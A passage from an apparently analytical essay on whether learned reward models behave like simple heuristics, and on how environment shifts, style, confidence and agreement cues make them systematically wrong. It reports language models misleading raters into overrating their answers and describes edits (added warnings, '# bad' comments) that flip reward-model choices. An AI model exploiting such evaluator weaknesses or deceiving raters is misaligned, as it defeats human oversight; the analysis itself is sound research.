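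The contests still show that a crude rule can beat a standard method when data are scarce, but Parpart and colleagues refute the idea that ignoring information is itself an advantage. A designer can get the benefit without discarding any cue by regularising, as Şimşek did with the linear rules and as machine-learning engineers do routinely. Regularising limits how far a small sample can move the weights.

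### The same argument with two populations

In all of these contests, as in the studies of dominance and cue weights, the training and test cases came from the same population. The variance argument therefore applies to new cases from the same environment, and extending it to a changed environment requires further justification.

The formula shows what that step involves. Count bias as positive when the average prediction is too high. If the true value for a case moves by Δ between training and use, and nobody retrains the model, then

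expected error = (bias − Δ)² + variance + noise.

In an invented example, a simple model predicts 1 unit too low on average and its predictions have a variance of 1, while a flexible model has no bias and a variance of 3. Leaving out noise, which is the same for both, expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 2 for the simple model and 3 for the flexible one.

| Change in the true value | Simple model | Flexible model |
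|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Rises by 2 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Falls by 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

The simple model has the lower variance in every row. It predicts less accurately than the alternative when the true value moves away from the value it is biased towards, and much more accurately when the true value moves closer. The old training sample cannot show which of these will happen.

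Variance does matter under one kind of shift, when the relation between cues and criterion stays the same but the new cases fall outside the range seen in training. A high-degree polynomial fitted to thirty days of one year can predict absurd temperatures when extended beyond December, and those predictions will vary with the sample of days used to fit it. A flatter curve stays near plausible values, but it will be accurate there only if the pattern it assumes continues.

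Low variance doesn't help when a cue changes sign, because any rule that keeps the old sign then counts the cue in the wrong direction. Tallying is no safer here than weighting the cues fully, because most of its accuracy comes from having the signs right.

### Google Flu Trends and last week's number

The best-known evidence that simple rules cope well with change comes from predicting influenza. In 2009 a team led by Jeremy Ginsberg published Google Flu Trends, a model that estimated the share of American doctor visits related to flu. It combined 45 variables, chosen from 50 million search queries, and was fitted to data from 2003 to 2007. That year it missed the swine flu outbreak, which began outside the usual winter season. Google expanded the model to about 160 variables, and the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google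 updated the model twice more, then shut it down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses one data point. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the latest weekly figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. These errors are based on the CDC's final figures, which forecasters would not have had at the time. With the first published figures, where those exist, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. A regression on the same data point, refitted every week, did slightly better than the rule on those first figures, with an error of 0.24.

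The researchers suggest several reasons. The Google model had learned that flu comes in winter, but in 2009 it came outside winter. News reports may also have led people to search out of curiosity, making queries about flu symptoms a worse sign of illness. More generally, the researchers think simple rules tend to work well when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways, while complex algorithms do better in stable conditions.

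The economist Jennifer Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, accepts the numbers but disputes the explanation, arguing that the rule predicted better because it adapts. If flu accounts for 2% of visits for years and then jumps to 5%, a fixed model centred on 2% will be about 3 points too low every week until someone updates it. A forecast based on last week's figure will be 3 points too low once, and from then on it will be centred on 5%. Such forecasts are noisier, however, because each one includes the random error in the previous week's figure. A complex model could also adapt in a similar way.

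A result in the flu paper supports Castle. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried a seasonal rule that uses the corresponding figure from the year before as its prediction. This rule is as simple as the winning one, since both use one data point and estimate no parameters, but its data are older. Its average error was 0.73 points, nearly twice that of Google Flu Trends.

Castle points out that last week's number also has a weakness, because it cannot forecast an epidemic during exponential growth. If cases double every week, the rule predicts half the true number every week, and repeating it does not correct this systematic error.

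A reward model rarely has an equivalent of the CDC's weekly report. It scores new answers using weights learned from old comparisons, and gets no later measurement of how good those answers were. Whatever its size, it therefore resembles the fixed model in Castle's example. The flu comparison is evidence for measuring the criterion often, but it is little evidence about whether a simpler reward model would perform better if left unchanged.

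### Emotions, hunger and evolutionary traps

Some AI researchers look for evidence about simple evaluations in a much older source. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, remarked that emotions are impressively useful for something so simple. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had just compared emotions to a value function. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage, could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. (The damage may also have impaired his thinking, so the case is only suggestive.)

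Sutskever told Patel that complex things can be very useful, but simple things are useful in a wider range of situations. He argued that people inherited most of their emotions from earlier mammals, and that these emotions still serve them well in a very different world because they are simple. He gave hunger as a counterexample, though he wasn't sure it counts as an emotion, because it fails to guide people correctly where food is abundant.

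It is hard to credit simplicity for the supposed success of fear and affection in a changed environment, because hunger is at least as simple and fails there. A better explanation is that some relations between feeling and benefit have survived and others have not. Falling from a height is still dangerous, and people still depend on one another. Eating whenever food was available made sense when the next meal was uncertain, but with a full refrigerator the same urge often leads people to overeat. People also learn throughout their lives what to fear and whom to trust, so emotions may have stayed useful partly because they adapt, as in the flu case.

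Biologists call these failures in animals evolutionary traps. In a trap, a cue that used to lead animals to good choices leads them to bad ones after the environment changes, even though better options remain available. Mayflies, for example, find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt can polarise light in the same way, sometimes more strongly than a pond, so mayflies lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. Street lamps behind the beach can draw them inland instead.

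Biologists also distinguish traps in which animals find the bad option as attractive as the good one from severe traps, in which they prefer the bad one. The first kind resembles an evaluator that has become useless, while a severe trap is a systematic error. Mayflies can face a severe trap if they are more attracted to stronger polarisation and a road polarises light more strongly than water. They will then choose the road even with a stream beside it.

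These examples show that such failures occur, but not how often. Biologists report failures like mayflies landing on roads, and have less reason to report the many cues that still work. Sutskever's examples are biased the other way, because people notice that emotions still work and rarely list the ones that have stopped being useful.

There are also good reasons to distrust arguments from evolution to trained AI. Natural selection acts on genomes, which shape brains that learn from experience, so evolution influences an animal's evaluations only indirectly. Training directly adjusts a reward model's weights in response to particular comparisons. Developers can notice a failure, collect new comparisons and retrain in weeks, while a species of insect may need many generations to lose an attraction to asphalt. Sutskever told Patel that there was no great machine-learning counterpart to emotions,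 because value functions did not play a prominent role in training at the time. He also said that current models generalise dramatically worse than people. If so, the resilience of human emotions is weak evidence of how well a learned value function would work in a new environment.

These differences make any estimate of how often or how badly learned evaluators will fail less reliable. They matter less to how a trap works, which requires only that an evaluator relies on a cue and that the cue stops indicating the criterion before anyone corrects the evaluator. Retraining corrects an evaluator faster than evolution does, but the environment can also change faster, because a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores may give noticeably different answers within days.

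### Large networks with plenty of data

The neural network that Chater and colleagues tested had nine inputs and two hidden units, and it learned from at most 6,806 comparisons. A modern reward model has billions of weights and starts with a great deal of knowledge from earlier training on text, so results from the small contests apply to it only in part.

Simple rules have less of an advantage as data accumulate. In a set of house prices that Parpart and colleagues reanalysed, take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons but worse after 100. A reward model trained on enough comparisons from the right population has little variance left for a simpler rule to remove.

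The number of weights is also a poor measure of variance in large networks. As a network grows, its error on new cases can rise and then fall again once the network is big enough to fit its training data perfectly, a pattern called double descent. Earlier training on text probably acts as a kind of prior, since the comparisons adjust an existing network rather than train one from scratch. If so, a reward model lies somewhere between the extremes that Parpart and colleagues studied, and they found the best predictions in that middle range.

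A dataset of a hundred thousand comparisons may include only a dozen about tenancy law, and for those the reward model is close to the conditions of the 2010 simulations. The first prediction is therefore that when there are few comparisons of the relevant kind and the population stays the same, limiting how far those comparisons can move the scores will improve the reward model's choices. This has been only partly tested, because the experiments used linear rules and other small models.

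More data from the old environment cannot correct the error caused by a shift, because it only makes the model's estimate of the old relation more precise. In the invented example, enough training cases would reduce the flexible model's variance from 3 to almost 0, but if the true value then changed by 2, the model's error would still be about 4.

A second prediction is that simplicity alone will not protect a reward model when a cue reverses direction. The experiments on small samples did not test this. The larger model may have an advantage, because it can use information that the simpler one ignores. If long answers used to be thorough and are now mostly padded, a rule that only counts words cannot distinguish thorough answers from padded ones. A model that also detects repetition might, but only if its training data included enough padded answers for it to learn that repetition is a bad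 sign.

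## Do learned reward models and value functions behave like heuristics?

A neural reward model processes every word of an answer, so it is not frugal in the way take-the-best is, but it may still make the same choices as a frugal rule. If one cue was enough to predict the labels in training, the network can learn to base its score almost entirely on that cue.

Researchers can test for this by changing a cue while keeping the content the same. *DynaCF* (2026) sets out one version. It starts from an answer that people preferred and one that they rejected, and rewrites the preferred answer so that its content stays the same but its formatting, length or tone becomes neutral. With r for the reward model's score, the margins before and after are

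m = r(preferred) − r(rejected) and m′ = r(rewritten) − r(rejected).

The difference between m and m′ measures how much the surface features contributed to the margin. If m′ is negative, the model ranks the rejected answer above the rewritten one. For example, if the preferred answer scores 2.0, the rejected answer 1.2 and the rewritten preferred answer 0.9, the margin drops from 0.8 to −0.3. The surface features therefore contributed 1.1 points, which is more than the original margin.

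The opposite test keeps the surface the same and makes the content wrong. A rule that used only surface cues would give both versions the same score. Many evaluators probably use both surface cues and content, so they behave like heuristics only to some degree.

### A one-cue rule inside a network

The clearest case is an old and very small experiment by Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020). In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, they trained networks to predict the reward in simple games. In one game, an agent moved around a grid towards a goal block placed at random in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. The network saw images of the grid before and after each move and learned from the true rewards rather than from human judgements. Its output closely matched the true reward on moves from this game.

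The researchers then calculated how sensitive the output was to each pixel. The output depended mainly on the image after the move, although the game's own code uses the image before the move to find the goal's position. They guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which gives 1 if no goal block is visible and 0 otherwise. The two rules agree in the training game because the agent hides the only goal block by standing on it. To tell the rules apart, the researchers drew situations that the game never produces.

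| Situation after the move | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent covering one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, with the agent covering one | 1 | Large negative number |

The cue "no block visible" had a validity of 100% in the training environment, so more data from the same game would not have changed the network's rule.

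An agent can still choose well when a learned reward gives the wrong scores. In a new version of the game with a goal in each corner, the network's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Reaching a goal still scored higher than missing it, so agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. A systematic error requires the learned reward to rank the options in the wrong order. Michaud and colleagues describe an object that would cause this error by removing every goal block when the agent touches it. The learned reward would draw the agent to that object, and the agent would earn nothing. They did not build this version, so the failure is hypothetical.

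They found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest by blurring one part of the screen at a time. Blurring the score display, which changes at the same moment the reward arrives, affected the predicted reward most consistently. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the network relied on the ball's position instead. When the researchers removed the display from both games, the Seaquest predictions became much noisier, but the Breakout predictions stayed the same. The two networks were of the same kind and learned in the same way, but the one-step delay in Breakout led them to use different cues.

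### Confidence and agreement in language reward models

Fein and colleagues, who found length bias in both directions using padded maths answers, also tested how five reward models respond to confidence. They changed only the opening words, from "The answer is" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the right answer had this hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar result, in which stating a higher numerical confidence in an otherwise identical answer raised its score.

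To isolate agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a given reward model answered correctly on its own. They then added the user's suggested answer to each question and recorded how often the model preferred that suggestion.

| Reward model | Prefers a wrong suggestion | Prefers a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
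| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

A model that ignored suggestions would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. DeBERTa, in the last row, had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion, yet it chose the right answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it. Any change to the question seems to affect its scores, so its 63% is a poor measure of how much it favours agreement. The AllenAI model's result is clearer, because right suggestions hardly affected its choices while wrong ones changed them more than half the time. Tone can also distort such measurements, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that its own estimate of the preference for agreement may partly reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

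Other cues had smaller or less regular effects. Moving the right answer within a list of options changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model. Rewards also correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. That correlation averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks.

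The same study contains good evidence that reward models do much more than read off a few cues. For length, hedging and position, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated answers with the feature from answers without it, and subtracted that direction before the model computed its score. With all three directions removed, average accuracy on a broad benchmark went from 70.1% to 69.3%. Had the models decided mainly by these cues, their accuracy should have changed far more. (Some of the cue may survive the subtraction, since a network can store it along several directions.)

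After the hedging direction was removed, each model scored direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly. So the network already contained some information about whether an answer was right, but the confidence cue had been outweighing it.

Agreement was harder to isolate. Fein and colleagues could not reduce the models' preference for agreeing with wrong suggestions without also reducing their preference for agreeing with right ones or doing other damage. Agreement in these models is therefore not much like a separate term in a weighted sum.

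### Rewordings that reverse a choice

Some influences on a reward model's score have no obvious name. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for them by searching for edits that kept an answer's meaning but reversed the model's correct choice between two answers. The researchers calculated which five positions in each answer affected the score most, had GPT-4o reword the text there, and repeated this up to 15 times. On a harmlessness dataset, the edits reversed 38% to 53% of the pairs that three ordinary reward models had first ranked correctly.

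A cruder edit only added a sentence to each answer. The better answer got a caution, such as "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading", and the worse one got an endorsement. Trying up to five such pairs of sentences reversed 33% to 76% of the correct choices.

These percentages measure how often someone looking for a reversal can find one, and everyday rewording would presumably cause far fewer. The added sentences are also an imperfect test of surface cues, because a person might reasonably trust an answer less if it ended with a warning about itself.

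To see what the edits changed inside the models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them inactive for any one text. For one Skywork model, a classifier that used the raw activity distinguished the reversed rewordings from the original pairs only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the sparse features, it was right 95% of the time. The same classifier's accuracy was only 73% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, probably because it had partly been detecting GPT-4o's writing style.

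Suppressing 200 of the features that the edits had activated restored the right choice in 30% of that model's reworded test pairs, but caused errors in 14% of the unedited pairs. The features therefore caused some of the reversals, though apparently not most. When the researchers traced the effect back to individual words, the added warnings and endorsements stood out, but in the reworded answers many words contributed and none dominated. That looks more like a sum of many small cues, which nobody has listed, than like take-the-best.

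### Which moves are easy in Tetris

Some value functions are easier to compare with heuristics because they are linear and use features that people chose. In Tetris, the player places falling pieces of four squares one at a time, and every full row disappears. Most computer players score each possible placement by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of holes it would leave.

One successful early rule for playing Tetris came close to tallying. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* describes how Pierre Dellacherie, by his own account an average player, set the weights of the rule's six features by trial and error. He gave holes a weight of −4 and each of the other five features a weight of 1 or −1. The rule cleared 660,000 rows on average.

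*Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* examined BCTS, a controller that uses eight features and got its weights from an automatic search. At each turn, Şimşek, Simón Algorta and Amit Kothiyal removed every placement that another dominated, then every placement that another cumulatively dominated. The Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition, their research centre at the time, reports the medians.

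| Placements still to consider | Median per turn |
|---|---|
| All that BCTS treats as distinct | 17 |
| After removing dominated placements | 3 |
| After removing cumulatively dominated placements | 1 |

Neither step ever removes the placement that BCTS scores highest, so in at least half of the turns it was the only one left. In those turns, a player who knew only the signs and order of the eight weights would have made the same move as BCTS. A player who knew only the signs would usually have been left with about three candidates.

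Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, turned this structure into a training method. They gave a learner the signs of the eight features, filtered the moves by both kinds of dominance, and pulled the estimated weights towards one another. On a smaller board, the learner averaged more than 1,000 cleared rows after only three example decisions. The signs came from BCTS, though, which gave the learner a considerable head start.

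This suggests that where dominance is common, moderate errors in the sizes of a value function's weights will rarely change the chosen move. The prediction is only partly tested, because the evidence comes from Tetris and a linear rule.

One reviewer of *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* noted that the structures it describes appear especially in positions that good players reach. A weaker or differently trained player would meet other positions, perhaps with fewer easy choices. Another reviewer worried that the real lesson was that well-designed features make decisions easy. Tetris programmers chose features that anyone who has played can recognize as good or bad, such as holes, which are bad. A neural value function learns its own features, and one that is good in some positions may be bad in others. The researchers also found dominance in backgammon, but again with features designed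 for the game. The Center still considered it an open question whether dominance is common in other tasks that unfold over many steps.

### Where the cues come from

Raters often work quickly and on subjects they do not know well, so they have to judge partly by indirect signs, many of which work in ordinary conversation. Someone who gives a detailed, confident answer about a tax form probably knows more than someone who hesitates, partly because people who are unsure tend to say so, and because being confidently wrong is embarrassing. A language model can sound just as confident without admitting doubt or risking embarrassment. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues as finding that confident-sounding answers tend to get higher human ratings whether or not they are correct.

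The reward model learns from raters' choices, without data on their reasons. If raters choose confident answers because they take confidence as a sign of knowledge, training raises the scores of confident answers just as it would if they wanted confidence for its own sake.

As in the contests with small samples, a learner needs very few comparisons to pick up the direction of a cue. Suppose that a cue agrees with the raters' choices in a fraction v of pairs, with v above one half, and a learner sets its direction from a single pair. The learner gets the direction right with probability v and will then agree with raters in a fraction v of later pairs. Otherwise it will agree in only 1 − v of them. Its expected agreement is

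v² + (1 − v)².

Even in the worst case, when v is about 0.71, this is 83% of what the learner would achieve if it knew the direction. The Center attributes this bound to Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann. The calculation works equally well whether the raters' sign is a good or poor guide to quality.

Raters can also be wrong about the situation they are judging. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 211 people gave feedback on an agent navigating a grid. The researchers first taught participants how the grid worked, then used written instructions to alter that understanding. Participants' beliefs about the grid affected their feedback when they compared two routes, corrected a route and decided whether to switch the agent off.

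The trial measured feedback but did not test whether the error carries over into a trained reward model. That depends on how the training method interprets feedback, and standard methods assume that the rater and the learner understand the environment in the same way. For example, a rater might prefer the long way round because they wrongly believe that a bridge is closed. A learner that assumes the rater knows the bridge is open will interpret this preference as a dislike of bridges, and will keep penalising them even after the rater finds out the truth.

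Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, put the same point into a formula. Let Rᵢ be how much the rater values feature i, λᵢ how much of it the behaviour really has, and εᵢ how much of it the rater believes is there. Then

true value = R₁λ₁ + R₂λ₂ + … and rating = R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + …,

so the rating is wrong by the sum of the terms Rᵢ(εᵢ − λᵢ). They recall an experiment from 2017 in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watched a video and sometimes believed that the hand had the ball when it was only in front of it. If grasping is worth 1 point, then R = 1, λ = 0 and ε = 1, and a worthless movement earns full marks from a rater who wants exactly the right thing.

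Misleading cues can also come from sources other than raters, and better raters would not remove those cues. Michaud and colleagues' networks learned such cues from true rewards, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of reward models' preferences to the language models that developers build them from.

### Work that raters cannot check

If raters rely on signs when they cannot check an answer, their choices should become less accurate as checking gets harder. A simple model of the effect on training includes only pairs in which one answer sounds more confident, and assumes that the confident answer is better in 60% of them. Raters can check a fraction p of these pairs and always judge those correctly. In the rest, they pick the confident answer. They pick the better answer in p + 0.6(1 − p) of the pairs and the confident one in 0.6p + (1 − p). The last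 column of the table applies the earlier formula for a single cue, log(v / (1 − v)), where v is now the share of pairs in which raters pick the confident answer.

| Pairs that raters can check | Raters pick the better answer | Raters pick the confident answer | Learned weight of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 64% | 96% | 3.18 |

Confidence predicts quality equally well in every row, but its learned weight grows more than fivefold. A reward model that reproduced the raters' choices perfectly would pick the better answer 96% of the time in the first row and 64% in the last. Developers who tested it on more choices by the same raters would find no errors in either case.

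A reward model's scores should be less valid on work its raters could not check, and its errors should favour answers that look good. This prediction has been partly tested. Lang and Forré report a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which language models trained on human feedback misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. This supports the claim about raters, but no published experiment appears to have grouped one reward model's tasks by how well raters could check them and compared the model's accuracy across the groups.

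The model's predicted error is probably too high, because real raters do not switch cleanly between checking everything and trusting the tone. Developers can also change p by hiring specialists, allowing more time or running a program against a set of tests, which should reduce the predicted error.

### What the analogy supports

The results on dominance and cue weights approximate a neural reward model reasonably well when cues act more or less separately from the rest of the answer, as length and hedging seem to. They poorly describe the effect of agreement with the user, which is closely tied to the model's use of correct information. There is no evidence that reward models check cues one at a time.

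Explaining a bias as a heuristic that has stopped working requires evidence that it once worked, and there is some evidence for the bias toward longer answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared a learned reward with a "gold" reward that stood in for true quality, using answers written before reinforcement learning. Both rewards rose with the logarithm of length at almost the same rate, and for one reward model the slopes differed by only 0.004.

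If right answers are equally likely to appear in every position, position was never a valid cue, so a preference for the last option in a list is a defect that no change of environment explains. The goal-block rule, by contrast, was perfect in training and wrong only outside it. Confidence is harder to classify because matched answers show that it has a large effect on the score, but not how often the confident answer was better in the training data. To predict a systematic error, we need to know both how much a cue influences the score and how valid it is in the old and new populations.

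## Which changes in the environment make an evaluation systematically wrong?

An evaluator becomes systematically wrong when the cues that decide most of its choices start to favour the worse option. Other changes only bring its accuracy closer to chance or have no effect. The outcome depends on how the evaluator weights the cues, as a small invented example shows.

### Three cues and two rules

Suppose that three cues each favour one option in every pair, with validities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their errors are independent. Take-the-best always follows the first cue and is right in 80% of pairs. Tallying follows the majority, so it is right when at least two cues are right, which can happen in four ways.

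| Cues that are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336 |
| First and second only | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224 |
| First and third only | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144 |
| Second and third only | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084 |

The four add up to 0.788, so the two rules are almost equally accurate here. If the environment then changes but the rules don't, take-the-best still checks the same cue first, and both rules still use every cue in its old direction.

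| Change in the environment | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.788 |
| First cue falls to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| First cue falls to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.558 |
| Third cue falls to 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.674 |
| First and third cues swap validities | 0.60 | 0.788 |
| Validities hold, but errors become nested | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the second cue is wrong whenever the first is, and the third is wrong whenever the second is. All three are wrong in 20% of pairs, only the second and third in another 10%, and only the third in another 10%. Tallying is wrong in the first two groups, or 30% of pairs.

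Neither rule is safer under every change. Take-the-best is unaffected by changes that leave its one cue alone, but tallying performs much better when that cue fails. The only result below 0.5 in the table comes from reversing the cue that take-the-best uses for all its decisions.

Tallying can also fall below chance, but it takes a more extreme reversal. If the first cue has validity v, tallying is right in 88% of the pairs where that cue is right and 42% of the pairs where it is wrong. Its accuracy is therefore

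0.88v + 0.42(1 − v) = 0.42 + 0.46v,

while the accuracy of take-the-best is simply v. Tallying is the better rule as soon as v drops below about 0.78, but it does worse than chance only when v is below 0.17.

The earlier theory of simple rules does not cover these reversals. Hogarth and Karelaia showed in a three-cue analysis how much take-the-best depends on cue order, but they assume the direction of every cue is known.

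Whether a trained evaluator resembles take-the-best or tallying depends partly on its training environment. Suppose a linear reward model learns from plentiful, correct choices in the original environment. Because the cues err independently, each gets the weight it would have on its own, which is log(v / (1 − v)) for a cue of validity v. The three weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The last two add up to 1.25, so together they cannot overturn the first. The model therefore makes the same choices as take-the-best, although it uses all three cues to set its confidence. If the validities were 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, the second and third weights would together exceed the first, and the same training would produce the choices of tallying.

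### What can change

The next table extends the example to the main kinds of shift. "Nil" means that accuracy stays the same, "random" that it drops but not below 50%, and "systematic" that it drops below 50%. Even a rule that is right half the time may favour long answers every time, which matters once developers train a system on the rule's scores. The last column summarises the evidence for reward models.

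| What changes | Evaluator ruled by one cue | Evaluator that spreads its weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often kinds of case occur | Nil if the cue works equally well in every kind; systematic if kinds where it misleads take over | The same, but only where most of the weight misleads | Partly tested |
| Size of validities, with all still above 0.5 | Random if its cue weakens, otherwise nil | Random | Partly tested |
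| Order of validities | Random | Nil if weights are equal, otherwise random | Untested |
| Direction of the main cue | Systematic | Random; systematic if the reversal is nearly complete | Tested |
| Direction of a minor cue | Nil | Random | Partly tested |
| Correlation between the cues' errors | Nil | Random; systematic in extreme cases | Untested |
| A feature that never varied in training | Nil to systematic | Nil to systematic | Tested |
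| The criterion itself | Systematic where the better option changes | Systematic where the better option changes | Untested |

Real shifts often combine several rows. New options that force trade-offs, for instance, change both the mix of cases and the correlations between cues.

### When the main cue reverses

The best evidence on reversal comes from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built to separate substance from style. Each item has a right and a wrong answer from the same language model, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in three of them, the wrong answer does in another three, and the styles match in the rest.

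Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and even Skywork-Reward, a leading model at the time, was right in only 46.6% of comparisons where style favoured the wrong answer. In one item about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47, and adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

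The problem persists in more recent work. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) started from the language model Gemma 2 9B and trained five copies of a reward model on a widely used set of comparisons. They report these average accuracies on the benchmark.

| Style | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Favours the right answer | 87.6% |
| Matched | 70.6% |
| Favours the wrong answer | 42.4% |

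In the training data, style somewhat predicted which answer people preferred. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open data sets. Length is therefore a weak cue, but the model's accuracy changes by 45 percentage points depending on which answer has the more elaborate style.

A rule that used only style would score 100% in the first row and 0% in the last, and a rule that ignored style would score about the same in all three. The reward model lies between them. Its accuracies happen to be close to those of tallying in the invented example, which is right in 88% of pairs when the first cue is right and 42% when it is wrong. If every pair in a population differed in style and the model's accuracies held, it would fall below 50% overall only when the more elaborate answer was better in fewer than about 17% of pairs. The usual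 link between style and quality would therefore have to reverse almost completely to make the model systematically wrong across a whole population, but it is already systematically wrong in the subset of pairs where style misleads.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this competition between substance and style with a simple formula. It splits a reward r into the true acceptability of an answer, q, and a spurious component, s:

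r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where α is between 0 and 1. The reward prefers a worse answer B to a better answer A when

(1 − α)(s_B − s_A) > α(q_A − q_B).

With α = 0.7 and A ahead by 0.2 on true acceptability (q), B wins if it leads by more than 0.47 on the spurious component (s). How often this happens depends on how q and s occur together. In training, answers with a high s might tend to have a high q, so the formula rarely makes a mistake. In a population where answers with a high s tend to have a low q, the formula can often pick the worse answer, even though r hasn't changed.

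Bharadwaj and colleagues provide a second test by comparing cues in the training data with the same cues in rewritten answers. People had favoured both list formatting and jargon in the training data. In the rewritten pairs, which changed one feature at a time, list formatting predicted people's choices better than before and jargon predicted them less well. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 15% of the list-formatting pairs but more than half of the jargon pairs. This fits the prediction that reward models err more on cues that have lost predictive value.

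The reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs. A reversal cannot explain this error, because vagueness was related to people's choices in much the same way as in the training data. Vague answers may usually have come with another attractive feature, such as covering many topics, but the experiment does not show this. The human judgements also cover only 100 pairs per feature, so a disagreement rate just above half would be hard to distinguish from chance.

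A change in the evaluator can also cause a reversal. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to be biased against long answers make errors where length is a sign of a better answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar result for two methods of reducing the influence of length, both of which more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people prefer the longer answer.

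Wang and colleagues faced the same trade-off. They reweighted the training pairs to improve accuracy where style favours the wrong answer, then retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on those comparisons and fell by 14.0 points where style favours the right answer, while overall accuracy barely changed. Which model is better depends on how often style will favour the right answer in use.

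### When a lesser cue reverses or cues weaken

A cue can reverse without making an evaluator systematically wrong if the evaluator also relies on other information. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case in RewardBench, a popular test of reward models. In all of its maths problems, the right solution gave its final answer in a box and the wrong one gave it under the heading "# Answer", so format alone identified the right solution. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy dropped from over 95% to as low as 73%.

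The accuracy of a rule that used only the format would have fallen from 100% to 0%, so the reward models must have judged most of these pairs by something else, presumably including the mathematics. It is unclear how well the format predicted correctness in their training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when such a cue reverses than of why the models relied on it, so the table lists minor cues as partly tested.

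Wu and colleagues made 28 kinds of change, most of which should not affect which answer is better. For example, they paraphrased questions and answers, swapped letters to imitate typing mistakes, and added spaces around punctuation. They also trained a reward model, and its average accuracy across the changes shows how much such edits can lower accuracy.

| Type of question | Original | After the changes |
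|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% |

These averages stay above 50%, so the added error is random in the terms used here. However, some of the more adversarial individual changes pushed leading reward models below chance. One edit to computer code added "# bad" after every line of the right program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one, without affecting what either program did. Besides weakening old cues, edits like these add new ones that favour the wrong answer.

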